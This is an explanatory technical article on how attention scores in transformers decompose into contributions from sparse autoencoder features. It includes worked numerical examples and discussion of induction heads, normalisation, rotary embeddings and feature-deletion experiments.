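# Which sparse features determine an attention score: why the most active feature may not be the one that matters, and how to find those that do

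## What is an attention score, and what is a sparse feature?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and contains many small units, called attention heads, that move information from one token to another. For each pair of tokens, a head computes a number called the attention score, and these scores determine which tokens the head draws information from. To find out why a score is high, researchers often break the vectors behind it into features, usually with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Features are directions that tend to correspond to some recognisable property of the text, such as "this token is a first name". Dozens of features may be active on one token, some strongly and some weakly. The strongest ones don't always account for the score, because of how heads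 compute scores and how autoencoders produce features.

### From the residual stream to a score

A model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token position the residual stream. The vector had 512 entries in the first transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), and can have tens of thousands in large models. By the middle layers, it holds much more than the identity of its own token, because earlier attention heads have added information from other positions.

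An attention head connects two positions. Write $x_q$ for the residual stream at the token that looks, and $x_k$ for the residual stream at a token it may look at. The head has two learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which project these long vectors down to short ones with $d_{head}$ entries, often 64 or 128. The product $W_Q x_q$ is the query vector and $W_K x_k$ is the key vector. The attention score is their scaled dot product:

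$$s = \frac{(W_Q x_q)\cdot(W_K x_k)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large and positive when two long vectors point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ keeps the numbers in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues reason that if the entries of both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{head}$. With 64 entries, the dot product then has a typical size of about 8, and dividing by $\sqrt{64}=8$ reduces that to about 1.

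The score can be divided among features because it is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in $x_q$ when $x_k$ is fixed and linear in $x_k$ when $x_q$ is fixed. For example, if $x_k$ is a sum of ten parts, the score is the sum of the ten scores that the parts would produce separately with the same $x_q$. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) base their whole method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* on this property.

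The formula is slightly more complicated in real models. Many normalise the residual stream before the projection, which Kamath and colleagues handle with a linear approximation. Many also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their positions in the text. The rotation is a fixed matrix for a given pair of positions, so the score is still bilinear, but it also depends on the distance between the positions, even if the residual stream doesn't represent that distance.

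### From scores to an attention pattern

One score does not settle how much a head attends to a token. For each query token the head computes scores against every token it may use, which in an ordinary language model means the query token itself and everything before it. The softmax function then turns those scores into weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one over the keys. Together they form the attention pattern for that query. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

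Adding 5 to all three scores leaves the weights at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because every exponential grows by the same factor, $e^5$, which cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. If one token's score is one point higher than another's, its weight is about 2.7 times as large, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that differences in scores fully determine attention. Some models add a constant bias vector to every key. Morrow (2026) points out in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that, for a given query, this bias changes every key's score by the same amount, so it has no effect on the attention pattern and designers could leave it out.

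Two other matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head moves once the attention pattern is fixed. $W_V$ turns the residual stream at each key token into a value vector. The head averages these vectors using the attention weights, then $W_O$ maps the average back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result at the query token. Elhage and colleagues call the part that does this copying the OV circuit, and the part that alone computes the attention scores the QK circuit. To argue for treating the two separately, they imagine running a model once to record its attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In a model made only of attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, and the recorded patterns contain all the information about where the heads attended.

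### An example: the induction head

Induction heads show how different the two circuits can be. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then occurs again, the head attends from the second A to B and raises the probability that B comes next.

*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, an undated write-up of a two-week research project, uses the prompt "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D". The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so the right continuation is "urs", and a small model with two attention layers gives it a probability of 0.89. Two heads cooperate to produce this:

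1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies over what that token was. The residual stream at "urs" now includes the information "the previous token was D".
2. In the second layer, the induction head's key vector at "urs" carries "I follow D". Its query vector at the final token carries "I am D". The two match, and the score is high.
3. The head's OV circuit copies "urs" from the attended position and raises its probability as the next token.

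So the attention score at "urs" depends on the neighbouring token. The identity of "urs" affects what the head copies but hardly affects the score. A feature for "this token is urs" could therefore be strongly active there and have almost nothing to do with why the head attended to it.

The match can be looser in larger models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query side has a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key side has one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The copying step is the same as in literal induction.

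### Sparse autoencoders

The individual entries of a residual stream vector rarely mean anything on their own. The common explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a model represents more properties than its vectors have entries, by assigning the properties to overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to pull those directions apart. It takes in a vector $x$ and tries to rebuild it from a few items in a large dictionary. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

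$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero, so most entries of $f(x)$ vanish. Written out feature by feature, the original vector is

$$x = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, or how strongly the feature is active on this token. The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, a column of $W_{dec}$. The last term, $\varepsilon(x)$, is the reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that the SAE does not reconstruct. Training penalises the size of this error, and it also penalises active features so that the SAE uses few of them.

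An SAE's L0 is the average number of features active per token. He and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model Qwen3-1.7B with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features and a target L0 of 80 or 160. With the larger dictionary and an L0 of 80, roughly one feature in 800 is active on a typical token, which still leaves 80 candidates for explaining any one score.

The encoder determines whether a feature is active and how strongly, and the decoder direction determines what the feature then adds to the vector. Only that addition can reach an attention head. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) fixes every decoder direction at length one, so that a feature's activation equals the length of what it adds. Without a convention like this, comparing the activations of two features makes little sense, because doubling $d_i$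 and halving $f_i$ gives the same vector.

The reconstruction error can affect attention substantially. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* reports a test on an induction head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using the "Mr D" prompt. The head's attention weight on "urs" fell from 0.63 to 0.13 when the SAE's reconstruction was used. Most of what made the head attend strongly to "urs" was missing from the features, so no ranking of them could have recovered it.

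Researchers can train an SAE on any vector in the model. To study attention scores, they commonly use either the residual stream or a head's own query and key vectors. Kamath and colleagues train on the residual stream. All the heads in a layer then share one set of features, but each head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ must be applied to the decoder directions to calculate the features' effect on a score. The "Mr D" experiments trained on query and key vectors instead. For the induction head in the two-layer model, each dictionary held 8,192 features, with an average of 110 active on a query vector and 92 on a key vector. *S³-Attention* (2026) describes a variant that trains one SAE on key vectors and reuses it on query vectors, so both use the same numbered features.

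Training on query and key vectors removes the projection step, but an activation on one side still has no fixed meaning for the score. Morrow proves that a model can trade size and direction between $W_Q$ and $W_K$ without changing any score. The simplest case is to double every query vector and halve every key vector. All the scores stay the same, yet an SAE for the query vectors would now need to produce activations twice as large. (Rotary embeddings restrict these trades but still permit this one.)

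### What a feature's label describes

An SAE produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers usually look at the texts on which it is most active. The pipeline in *FADE* (2025), for example, runs a dataset through the model and keeps the thousand samples with the highest activation for each feature. A language model then writes a description from those samples. Some pipelines sample more widely, such as the one in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which draws documents from across the range of activations. It then checks the description by having the language model use it to predict where the feature will be active.

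Both procedures describe the inputs that activate a feature, not what the rest of the model does with it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) artificially strengthened features and found that the standard descriptions failed to capture the effect on the model's output. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats such labels as brief aids to interpretation and warns against reading them as definitive names. This caution applies especially to attention, because we can't tell from a label such as "first name" whether a particular head's $W_K$ passes that feature's direction on or discards it.

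Ablation is a more direct way to learn what a feature does. It means removing part of a computation, most simply by setting it to zero, and rerunning the computation to see what changes.

An encoder computes a feature's activation from one token's vector, whereas an attention score depends on a pair of tokens and a particular head. The same feature, equally active on the same token, can therefore raise that token's score for one query and lower it for another. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* notes in a parenthesis that the activations on a token do not always identify the features that give the largest dot product. Given a head and two tokens, which of the many active features does the score depend on?

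## Why can a strongly active feature add little to an attention score?

An SAE's encoder never receives the query vector, so a feature's activation doesn't indicate how well the feature's direction aligns with the query. Splitting the attention score into one term per feature shows how much that alignment matters.

### The contribution of one feature

Take an SAE trained on the residual stream, and fix the query vector $q = W_Q x_q$. Replacing $x_k$ with the SAE's sum of activations $f_i$ times decoder directions $d_i$, plus the bias $b_{dec}$ and the error $\varepsilon$, splits the score into a term for each feature and two leftover terms:

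$$s = \sum_i \frac{f_i\,(q\cdot W_K d_i)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} \;+\; \frac{q\cdot W_K b_{dec}}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} \;+\; \frac{q\cdot W_K\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

The contribution of feature $i$ is its own term in the sum:

$$c_i = \frac{f_i\,(q\cdot W_K d_i)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

To calculate a feature's contribution to the score, we project its decoder direction into the head's key space with $W_K$, take the dot product with the query, multiply by the feature's activation and divide by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$. If the SAE was trained on the head's key vectors instead, as in *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, the decoder directions are already in key space, so $W_K$ isn't needed and the contribution is $c_i = f_i\,(q\cdot d_i)/\sqrt{d_{head}}$.

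A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the contribution is also

$$c_i = \frac{f_i\;\lVert W_K d_i\rVert\;\lVert q\rVert\;\cos\phi_i}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the angle between the query and the projected direction. The query's length is the same for every feature on the token, so it can't affect their order. The projected length and the angle can. Ranking features by activation gives the right order only if these two happen to be similar for all of them, and an SAE's training objective, which is to rebuild $x_k$ from few features, does nothing to bring that about.

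The formula for the query side is the mirror image. If query-side feature $j$ has activation $g_j$ and decoder direction $e_j$, and $k = W_K x_k$ is the key vector, then

$$c_j = \frac{g_j\,(k\cdot W_Q e_j)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

The key-side terms and the query-side terms each add up to the same score, so adding the two lists together would count it twice. Splitting both sides at once gives a table of contributions from pairs of query-side and key-side features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) derives this version, with extra terms for the biases.

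### A worked example

Suppose a head has $d_{head}=4$, so $\sqrt{d_{head}}=2$, and the query vector is $q=(4,0,2,0)$. Three features are active on the key token, and there is also a constant term. All directions below are already in key space.

| | Activation | Key-space direction | Dot product with $q$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 10 | (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0.4) | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Feature B | 2 | (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0.1) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
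| Feature C | 5 | (−0.3, 0.5, 0, 0.8) | −1.2 | −3.0 |
| Constant | – | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Score | | | | 4.4 |

For A, the dot product is $4\times0.1 + 2\times0 = 0.4$, because the query's other two entries are zero. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 2 gives 2.0.

B is the least active of the three features but contributes the most. All three directions have the same length, about 0.99, so the reversal comes entirely from their angles to the query. B's direction is 6 degrees from the query, A's is 85 degrees and C's is 106. A is five times as active as B, but its direction's dot product with the query is eleven times smaller. Most of A's direction lies along the second entry, where this query is zero. Anyone looking only at the key vector would conclude that A dominates it, since A adds a vector of length 9.9 and B adds one of length 2.

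### What the key projection discards

In the example, the directions had already been through $W_K$. For an SAE trained on the residual stream, that projection accounts for much of the gap between a feature's activation and its contribution to the score. GPT-2 Small has a 768-dimensional residual stream, and each head has 64-dimensional keys, so $W_K$ maps a subspace of at least 704 dimensions to zero. A feature whose decoder direction lies entirely in that subspace contributes nothing to the head's scores through the key side, however active it is. The ratio of head size to residual stream size can be even smaller in other models. Elhage and colleagues put typical values between about a tenth and a hundredth.

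A random direction in 768 dimensions has on average a twelfth of its squared length in any given 64-dimensional subspace, so projecting it onto that subspace keeps about 29% of its length. In a 64-dimensional key space, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/8 in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. If $W_K$ stretched all its 64 dimensions equally, a random feature would therefore have only about 4% of the effect of a perfectly aligned one. Features are not random directions, and training favors heads that respond strongly to some of them, but we should still expect an arbitrary feature to contribute little to an arbitrary head's scores.

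$W_K$ doesn't in fact stretch all dimensions equally, and neither does $W_Q$. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe the combined effect with a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions with a strength for each pair. Applied to $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, it gives at most $d_{head}$ pairs: a query-side direction $u_r$, a key-side direction $v_r$ and a strength $\sigma_r$. The contribution of a key-side feature becomes

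$$c_i = \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\sum_r (x_q\cdot u_r)\,\sigma_r\,(v_r\cdot d_i)$$

A feature therefore adds much to the score only if it overlaps with some $v_r$, the query token's residual stream overlaps with the matching $u_r$, and that pair's strength $\sigma_r$ is large enough. This form also avoids an ambiguity in the earlier one. The rescaling between queries and keys that Morrow describes changes $\lVert q\rVert$ and $\lVert W_K d_i\rVert$, so only their product is meaningful, but it doesn't change any $\sigma_r$.

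The projection can also change which features resemble each other. In one head of Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found features that were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream but close together after the key projection. These features are almost interchangeable for that head, even though they are separate SAE features with different labels.

Training the SAE on key vectors avoids the problem of the 704 lost dimensions, but a large component of a key vector can still be perpendicular to the queries the head receives. Luger and colleagues similarly warn that high-variance directions in a head's activations may have no effect on the score.

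### The same feature with another query or another head

Suppose the key token from the example stays the same but the query changes to $(0,4,0,2)$, which has the same length as before. A now contributes 22.0, B contributes 0.2 and C contributes 9.0, while the constant adds nothing. The score rises from 4.4 to 31.2, and ranking the features by activation would now give the right order, even though their activations haven't changed. So a key token has no single list of "important features for attention", even within one head, because the list depends on the query token.

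Each head has its own matrices, so the same feature can have a different weight, or the opposite sign, in another head. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found that a "yellow" feature on the query side combined with a "banana" feature on the key side raised the score in one group of heads and lowered it in another. Liu and Deng searched the weights of three models for features with a concentrated role in attention and found that each typically has that role in only a few heads.

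The same thing happens outside attention. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features from an SAE-like dictionary that both seemed to be about green and were active on the same token of a prompt asking for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other changed nothing. But when the prompt asked for the hex code of green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. That feature fed into later parts of the model that were mostly about colour codes.

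### Contributions that cancel and contributions that add up

Activations in a standard SAE are never negative, but a feature's contribution to the score can be, because the dot product can be negative. In the example, C is quite active and lowers the score by 3.0. Without C, the score would be 7.4.

Percentages of the total score can mislead when contributions cancel. B's contribution happens to equal the whole score, so its share is 100%, but A's share is also 45%, the constant's is 23% and C's is −68%. If a large positive contribution and a similarly large negative one bring the score close to zero, dividing by the score gives absurdly large shares. It is safer to report contributions in units of the score itself.

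Many small contributions can also add up to more than one large one. Suppose 80 features are active on a token, the number He and colleagues aimed for in some of their SAEs. The strongest contributes 2.0 and each of the other 79 contributes 0.1. Those 79 add up to 7.9, nearly four times as much as the strongest. If their signs were random, they would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.9, positive or negative. You can't tell these cases apart from a list of the top few features unless it also gives the sum of the rest.

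Several of the contributions may reflect real and separate reasons to attend. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", Kamath and colleagues found that a match on the token "Mary" and a match on names of aunts and uncles raised the score independently. Other contributions may arise because many features share a small key space. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single attention heads on an artificial task in which they could control how tightly features were packed. Each head received 16 vectors and had to find the one that agreed with a "selector" vector on two hidden variables. When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, each coordinate of a variable on the query side interacted mainly with the same coordinate on the key side. When it had too few, coordinates of one variable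 also interacted with coordinates of the other, although the task did not call for matching them.

A head in a language model has perhaps 64 or 128 dimensions but must handle thousands of features, so some small contributions probably come from the same kind of crowding. Lee and colleagues leave open how often this happens in real models. Until someone measures it, a small non-zero contribution is weak evidence that the head has learned to use that feature.

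### Biases and reconstruction error

Features don't supply the whole score. Many models add a bias vector to the query and another to the key, which makes the unscaled score $(W_Q x_q + b_Q)\cdot(W_K x_k + b_K)$. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) multiplies this out into four terms:

- $W_Q x_q\cdot W_K x_k$ depends on both tokens.
- $b_Q\cdot W_K x_k$ depends only on the key token. It makes the head favour certain keys whatever the query token is.
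- $W_Q x_q\cdot b_K$ depends only on the query token, so it is the same for every key.
- $b_Q\cdot b_K$ is the same for every pair of tokens.

The last two terms come from the key bias, and softmax cancels them. The query bias doesn't cancel, so $q$ in the contribution formula has to be the full query vector, $W_Q x_q + b_Q$. The query bias can have an effect that is easy to interpret. In some heads, Kamath and colleagues saw it combine with general name features on the key side, which suggests that these heads favor names whatever the query token is.

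The SAE's bias, $b_{dec}$, acts like a key bias on the key side. For a given query, it adds the same amount to every key's score, as long as the model doesn't normalise or rotate anything. The constant in the worked example is such a term. It contributes 1.0 of the score of 4.4, but it also adds 1.0 to every competing key's score, so it doesn't affect where the head attends.

Reconstruction error, by contrast, varies from token to token. Liu and Deng leave it out of their derivation because, they argue, a well-trained SAE captures the dominant structure. Kamath and colleagues keep it as a separate component on each side, which seems better. SAE training penalises the length of the error, but the error's effect on a score depends on how much of it lies along the query. If the SAE in the example had missed a component of $(1,0,0,0)$ in key space, that component would be only a tenth as long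 as the vector A adds, yet it would contribute 2.0, the same as A. The loss can be severe in a real model, as it was for the GPT-2 Small induction head that lost most of its attention to "urs" under the SAE's reconstruction.

Keeping the error as a term ensures that the list always adds up to the true score and shows how much of that score the features fail to explain. Lee and colleagues, who find their features by comparing matching and non-matching pairs of queries and keys, use the unexplained remainder in the same way.

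### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation, a common way of normalising the residual stream before the projection, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues point out that nearly all of this leaves a decomposition no harder. Subtracting the average and multiplying by the learned weights are fixed linear operations, so both can be merged into $W_K$, and the learned bias becomes part of the key bias. Only the division complicates the decomposition, because the standard deviation depends on every feature in the vector at once.

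One way round this is to run the model, record the standard deviation at the key token, and treat that number as a constant. Calling it $\tau$, and writing $\tilde W_K$ for the key matrix after the merger,

$$c_i = \frac{f_i\,(q\cdot \tilde W_K d_i)}{\tau\,\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

With $\tau$ fixed, the terms again add up to the score exactly. All the features on one token share the same $\tau$, so their order doesn't change, but comparisons between tokens do. If the rest of the vector is twice as large at one token as at another, $\tau$ is also about twice as large at the first token, so a feature with the same activation at both contributes about half as much there.

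The formula treats $\tau$ as a constant, but deleting a feature from the model changes $\tau$. Removing a strongly active feature tends to shrink the vector, which lowers $\tau$ and magnifies every remaining contribution. So the change in the score can differ from $c_i$, and the difference is likely to be largest for the most active features.

Liu and Deng work from the weights alone, without running any text, so they have no recorded $\tau$ and instead normalise each decoder direction on its own. To see whether this distorts the order of the features, they compared the results with and without that step in 128 heads of the language model Gemma-2-9B. The average rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was between 0.902 and 0.985 on the query side and between 0.876 and 0.980 on the key side. The step evidently makes little difference to the order, but they didn't compare either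 version with the normalisation that the model applies to real text.

### Rotary positions

Rotary position embeddings make a feature's contribution depend on the distance between the two tokens. The model rotates the entries of each query and key vector in pairs, and each pair turns at its own speed. For a distance of $\Delta$ tokens, the score formula in *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) becomes, for a single feature,

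$$c_i(\Delta) = \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\sum_p \big[\alpha_p\cos(\theta_p\Delta) + \beta_p\sin(\theta_p\Delta)\big]$$

Here $p$ runs over the pairs, and $\theta_p$ is the angle by which pair $p$ turns per token. If $(q_1,q_2)$ and $(w_1,w_2)$ are the entries of the query and of the feature's projected direction $W_K d_i$ in pair $p$, then $\alpha_p = q_1w_1+q_2w_2$ and $\beta_p = q_1w_2-q_2w_1$. At distance zero, only the $\alpha_p$ terms remain, and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

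Changing the distance between tokens can greatly change a feature's contribution, even when the activations and the vectors before rotation stay the same. In the worked example, suppose the first two entries turn by 1 radian per token and the last two by 0.01 radians. At distance 0, A contributes 2.0 and B contributes 4.4, as in the table. At distance 1, A contributes 16.3 and B contributes 2.7. At distance 3, A contributes 0.7 and B contributes −2.8.

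Real heads have many pairs, which rotate at speeds from fast to very slow. *Full Attention Strikes Back* explains that the fast pairs make the score sensitive to small changes in distance, while the slow ones change smoothly and so preserve a match over long stretches of text. In B's case, the slow pair supplies about 0.8 at each of the distances above. Some models leave part of each vector unrotated, and *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the match from this part doesn't depend on position. A feature's contribution is fairly stable across distances if its projected direction lies mostly in slow or unrotated entries. Otherwise, its contribution at one distance is a poor guide to its contribution at another.

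Key biases don't cancel in models that have both biases and rotary positions, such as Pythia-160M. Franco and colleagues' formula rotates the key bias along with the rest of the key, so the term $W_Q x_q\cdot b_K$ varies with the distance between query and key. Because the term is not equal for all keys, softmax doesn't remove it. The key-side term from $b_{dec}$ varies in the same way.

An exact decomposition is still possible, because the rotation is fixed for any one pair of tokens. Franco and colleagues show how to move the rotation and the biases out of the head's matrices and into the residual stream vectors, so that each head needs only one singular value decomposition. Their earlier method for rotary models used a separate matrix for each distance between tokens. The new method requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to have full rank and to be numerically well behaved, which they confirmed for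 GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

### What an activation does guarantee

An inactive feature ($f_i = 0$) contributes nothing to the score ($c_i = 0$), whatever the query, head or distance. This rules out nearly the whole dictionary on any one token.

A cosine is at most 1, so the size of an active feature's contribution can't exceed $f_i\lVert W_K d_i\rVert\lVert q\rVert/\sqrt{d_{head}}$. In the worked example, this limit is 22.1 for A and 4.4 for B. B almost reaches its limit with the original query, and A almost reaches its limit with the second. For a given feature and query, with distance and normalisation fixed, the contribution $c_i$ is proportional to the activation $f_i$. Activations are therefore a reasonable guide to contributions when comparing the same feature on different tokens, but a poor one when comparing different features on the same token.

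The guarantee covers the feature, not the property its label describes. An SAE may fail to activate its "first name" feature on a token whose residual stream contains first-name information. That information is then in the reconstruction error or spread over other features, where it can still raise the score.

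## How does deleting one feature at a time show what a score depends on?

We can test whether the attention score between two tokens depends on a feature by deleting the feature and recomputing the score. Eoin Farrell did this in *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* for a GPT-2 Small previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it. Deleting each feature in the dictionary in turn shows which ones matter for that pair of tokens.

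### The deletion procedure

1. Train one SAE on the head's query vectors and another on its key vectors.
2. Run the model on a prompt, and choose one query token and one key token.
3. Encode the two vectors, rebuild each from its features, and compute the score of the rebuilt pair. This is the baseline.
4. Set one feature's activation to zero, leave all the other activations as they are, and rebuild the vector.
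5. Recompute the score.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every feature.
7. Plot the score against the feature number.

Most of Farrell's plot is a flat line at the baseline, because most features have no effect on the score between two given tokens. A feature can fall on this line because it is inactive, or because it is active but adds a vector nearly perpendicular to the vector on the other side of the dot product. A downward spike marks a feature that was raising the score, since the score drops without it, and an upward spike marks one that was lowering it.

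Farrell mentions downward spikes at features 96, 120, 173 and 21. The first three are red and the last is blue, but Farrell doesn't explain the colours or what the four features respond to. Features in this head mostly track a token's position in the text, and each covers about 10 to 20 positions, so it isn't surprising that several matter for the same pair of tokens.

He used this test because the features most active on a token are "not always the same as those that give the largest dot product". He calls the method simple and draws no significant conclusion from the plot. The plot illustrates the method, but because he doesn't compare the sizes of the spikes with the activations, it doesn't show how often the most active features differ from those that most affect the score.

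### Why one dot product can replace each rerun

When the SAE works directly on key vectors, there is no need to rebuild anything. Write $\hat q$ and $\hat k$ for the rebuilt query and key vectors, and $s$ for their baseline score. Deleting key-side feature $i$ removes $f_i d_i$ from $\hat k$, so the new score is

$$s_{-i} = \frac{\hat q\cdot(\hat k - f_i d_i)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} = s - \frac{f_i\,(\hat q\cdot d_i)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} = s - c_i$$

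Deleting a feature subtracts exactly its contribution from the score. In the running example, the baseline score is 4.4, and A, B and C contribute 2.0, 4.4 and −3.0. Deleting A leaves 2.4, deleting B leaves 0.0, and deleting C raises the score to 7.4. On a plot like Farrell's, B would have the deepest spike, even though it is the least active of the three features.

Inactive features contribute nothing, so we can skip them. For the induction head in Farrell's two-layer model, this cuts the work from 8,192 reruns to about 92 dot products per key token. A few real deletions are still worth running as a check, because their results will differ from the formula's if the code leaves out a bias or a rotary rotation.

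The same argument applies to query-side features, with the key vector held fixed. Deleting a feature on one side leaves the other vector whole, so it can't show which query features interact with which key features. The post *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* makes the same criticism of training separate sparse encoders on queries and keys.

### When a deletion and a contribution differ

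The equality depends on the score being linear in the vector that we edit. This fails for an SAE trained on the residual stream if the model normalises that vector before the key projection. Deleting a feature then changes the standard deviation from $\tau$ to some new value $\tau'$. Ignoring the learned bias, which the model adds after the division, the new score is

$$s_{-i} = \frac{\tau}{\tau'}\,(s - c_i)$$

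Suppose the vector's entries average zero, and A supplies 19% of the vector's squared length and is perpendicular to the rest. Removing A multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$. The remaining terms add up to 2.4, and dividing by 0.9 raises the total to about 2.7. Deleting A therefore lowers the score by about 1.7, although A contributes 2.0.

Normalisation can produce a spike even for a feature whose contribution is zero. If A's projected direction were perpendicular to the query and the score were still 4.4, deleting A would raise the score to about 4.9. On the plot, A would appear to suppress attention to this token, but it only makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it. Both numbers are correct, but deletion gives the score the head would compute without A, while the contribution is A's share of the score it did compute.

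Deleting a query feature and a key feature together removes from the score the sum of their separate contributions minus the part they supply jointly, because both contributions include that part.

The gap can be much larger if we delete a feature in an early layer and let the model recompute everything after it. The outputs of the layers in between may change when the feature is missing, and the change in score then includes the effects of those changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes path patching, which avoids this by letting an edit reach only one chosen component. If we also freeze the normalisation, deleting a feature along the path into a single head's keys changes the score by $-c_i$ again.

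Later components can also compensate for a deletion. Heimersheim and Nanda cite *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which found that backup components restored about 70% of what a deleted component had added to the output. Kamath and colleagues saw signs of the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they edited "name of aunt or uncle" features only where certain heads used them to compute scores. At first they had to edit the input to many heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by editing fewer than half as many.

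### One decisive feature in an induction head

Farrell's clearest result comes from the induction head in the two-layer model, with the "Mr D" prompt. Around 100 features are active on a typical vector there. The most active one on "urs" is key feature #5992, which responds to tokens that follow "D". He measured the probability that the model gave to "urs" as the next token:

| Features kept | Probability of "urs" |
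|---|---|
| All | 0.88 |
| All except #5992 | 0.008 |
| Only #5992 | 0.78 |

On this prompt, the head depends almost entirely on this feature. It is also the most active feature, so ranking by activation would have found it. That is plausible for this head because the SAE was already in key space, where the key projection could no longer discard anything, and the head mainly matches the previous token. Farrell concludes that a high L0 need not make a head hard to interpret, because only one or two of the active features may matter. The table reports output probabilities, though, so it measures the feature's effect on the score only indirectly.

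He also checked whether the deletion was specific to "D". He used a new prompt of 50 random tokens, repeated once, with "D" as the 30th token of each half, and subtracted #5992 from the key vectors throughout the first half. The model became much worse at predicting the token after the second "D" than at predicting other repeated tokens, as expected if the feature means "I follow D".

The feature apparently did less on its own in this prompt. When Farrell deleted all the other features at the token after the first "D", he had to multiply the activation of #5992 by five to recover a high probability. He doesn't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that the longer prompt divides attention among many more keys.

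### The Mary and John puzzle

Farrell had less success with a name-mover head in GPT-2 Small, a head that copies a name from earlier in the text. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", this head attends from the last token to "Mary", which is the correct next word. He trained SAEs with 256 features. The most active feature on "Mary" was #32, which responds to first names. The most active feature on the final "to" was #98, which responds when first names have appeared earlier.

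Farrell then took the dot product of every active query feature with every active key feature, without multiplying by the activations. Features #98 and #32 had the largest dot product. But the same pair had the largest one for both occurrences of "John", so it couldn't explain why the head attended more to "Mary", and Farrell left that question open.

An unweighted dot product measures only how well two directions match. Feature #32 might be twice as active on "Mary" as on "John", which would make its contribution twice as large at "Mary" without changing the dot product. Looking only at the top pair also misses any smaller terms that differ between the names. Because attention depends on differences between scores, computing the difference between every feature's contributions at "Mary" and at "John" would be more informative.

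*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much activations can matter when choosing which features to delete. It studies how Gemma-2-9B-Instruct answers true-or-false questions, using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Deleting the 16 SAE features whose decoder directions aligned best with the probe flipped 6.1% of the model's answers. Deleting 16 features chosen by a method that also took activations into account flipped 17.6%.

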